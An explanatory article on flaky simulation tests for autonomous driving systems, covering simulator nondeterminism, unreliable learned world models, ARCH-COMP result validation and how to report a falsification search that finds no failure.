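A simulator may give different results when the same test is repeated. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each. In 31.3 percent of them, the number of safety violations varied although the test had not changed. At one junction, the tested car sometimes drove through safely and sometimes got stuck facing a red car. In other repeats it hit the red car, and in one of those it also hit a motorcyclist.

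*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a follow-up by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, used a newer version of CARLA and different scenarios and found more variation. Over ten repeats, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6 percent) gave varying results, and collisions with other vehicles were among the violations most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. These figures overstate how often the verdict changes, because they also count scenarios with one collision in some repeats and two in others.

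In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up the scene. Fixing the setup wouldn't help when the system under test is itself random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm, so it may dispatch them differently when given the same input again.

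Searching makes the problem worse because a search keeps every scenario that fails, including those that fail by chance. If simulator noise alone gives each of 1,000 scenarios a 1 percent chance of a collision, the search will return about ten counterexamples, and each will recur in about one replay in a hundred. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, which covers five test setups, reports that flakiness was common and could significantly affect automated testing.

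Testers should replay each counterexample several times and report how often it fails. Discarding every test with mixed results is too drastic. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did this when assembling a dataset, which removed 1 to 5 percent of the tests, depending on the definition of failure. In a safety test, however, a crash that happens in three replays out of ten may be a real weakness, and there is about a 17 percent chance that it would not appear in any of five replays. Testers should also replay some tests that narrowly passed, because replaying only the failures can remove failures but not find new ones.

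A second simulator gives a more independent replay, but comparing results only after the search can waste effort. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes an earlier method that runs a separate search in each of two simulators and accepts the tests on which they agree. Because each search is guided by only one simulator, it can use its budget refining flaky tests that the comparison later rejects.

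### Learned simulators

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. It is attractive as a second simulator because nobody has to build the scene. *WorldFailBench* tested how well seven of these models reproduce the point at which a robot starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues used a conventional simulator to select 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes, with robot success rates that differed by at least 30 percentage points within each pair. They then ran the same robot controllers in the world models.

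In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2 percent), the world model understated the change. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 points.

Some understatement was likely because the study chose pairs with large changes, and almost any noisy estimate would tend to fall short of them. But when Zhang and colleagues reran the conventional simulator against itself, its estimates of the change differed by only 0.5 to 2 points on average, while the best world models were off by 46 to 50 points. Using such a model to confirm counterexamples would be risky because it could turn real failures into passes. Rerunning the reference simulator is good practice when checking any instrument because it shows how much disagreement to expect from chance.

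### Independent validation at ARCH-COMP

The ARCH-COMP falsification competition has checked submitted results since 2021. For every trial, each team submits the initial conditions, the full input signal, its own verdict and, if available, the robustness value. According to Khandait and colleagues, the organisers then check that

- the inputs stay within the permitted ranges;
- the verdict is correct;
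- the robustness value is consistent with the verdict.

The results tables list the number of validated counterexamples beside the number reported, and the two usually match. In 2026, however, the search method Part-X reported counterexamples in all ten trials on each of two fuel-control requirements, and the validator confirmed none of them.

A mismatch between a team's result and the validator's does not show which one is wrong. Both were right about the throttle angles that rounding had pushed up to 61.2 degrees. The organisers plan to look for bugs in the validator as well. The validator can't detect a badly chosen requirement, since it checks submissions against the same formula that the teams used.

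A company could adopt the same practice fairly cheaply. The test team would save the complete inputs of every counterexample, and someone else would rerun them on another machine with a separately written checker.

### What to report when the search finds nothing

ARCH-COMP also shows that finding no failure can be weak evidence that none exists. On AT1, the 120 speed limit, random sampling found no counterexample in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each under the fixed input format. Neither did ARIsTEO or ATheNA. CRLFal found one in every trial, after about 31 simulations on average, and GLLMPro found one on its first simulation every time. An engineer who saw only the 15,000 random simulations without a failure could easily have taken them as proof that the car obeys the limit.

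Statistical bounds also need checking. Part-X estimates what fraction of the possible inputs leads to failure. For CCx, the requirement on gaps between cars, it found counterexamples in nine of ten trials with freely chosen inputs, yet its reported lower and upper bounds on that fraction are both zero. Presumably the failing region was too small to register. The bounds for CC4 are also zero, although CRLFal usually falsified it.

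A useful test report therefore states the criterion, what it excluded, how often it is wrong and how hard the search tried. The best evidence on the last point is a planted fault. The tester deliberately damages the system, for example by delaying the brakes, and checks that the same search finds the resulting failure. Here is an invented example for a driverless car:

| What to state | Example |
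|---|---|
| Criterion | The gap to every other road user stays at or above 0.5 m, measured between body outlines 100 times a second |
| Exclusions | 140 of 2,000 runs, because the reference driver also broke the limit; 620 more were vacuous, with no road user within 50 m |
| Error rates | Flagged 0 of 300 known good runs; missed 2 of 60 planted violations, both involving bicycles |
| Search effort | 1,240 remaining runs, on dry roads only, with no failure; the same search found a planted one-second braking delay in 9 of 10 trials |

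An engineer reading this can see that the result doesn't cover wet roads and is only weak evidence about bicycles. The 140 excluded runs may still be worth reviewing, for the reasons given earlier about unavoidable collisions. If the tester drew the scenarios at random from realistic traffic, the 1,240 clean runs suggest a failure rate below about 0.24 percent in the situations tested. If a falsifier chose the scenarios, the runs don't support that estimate, and the planted braking delay is better evidence of what the search would have caught.
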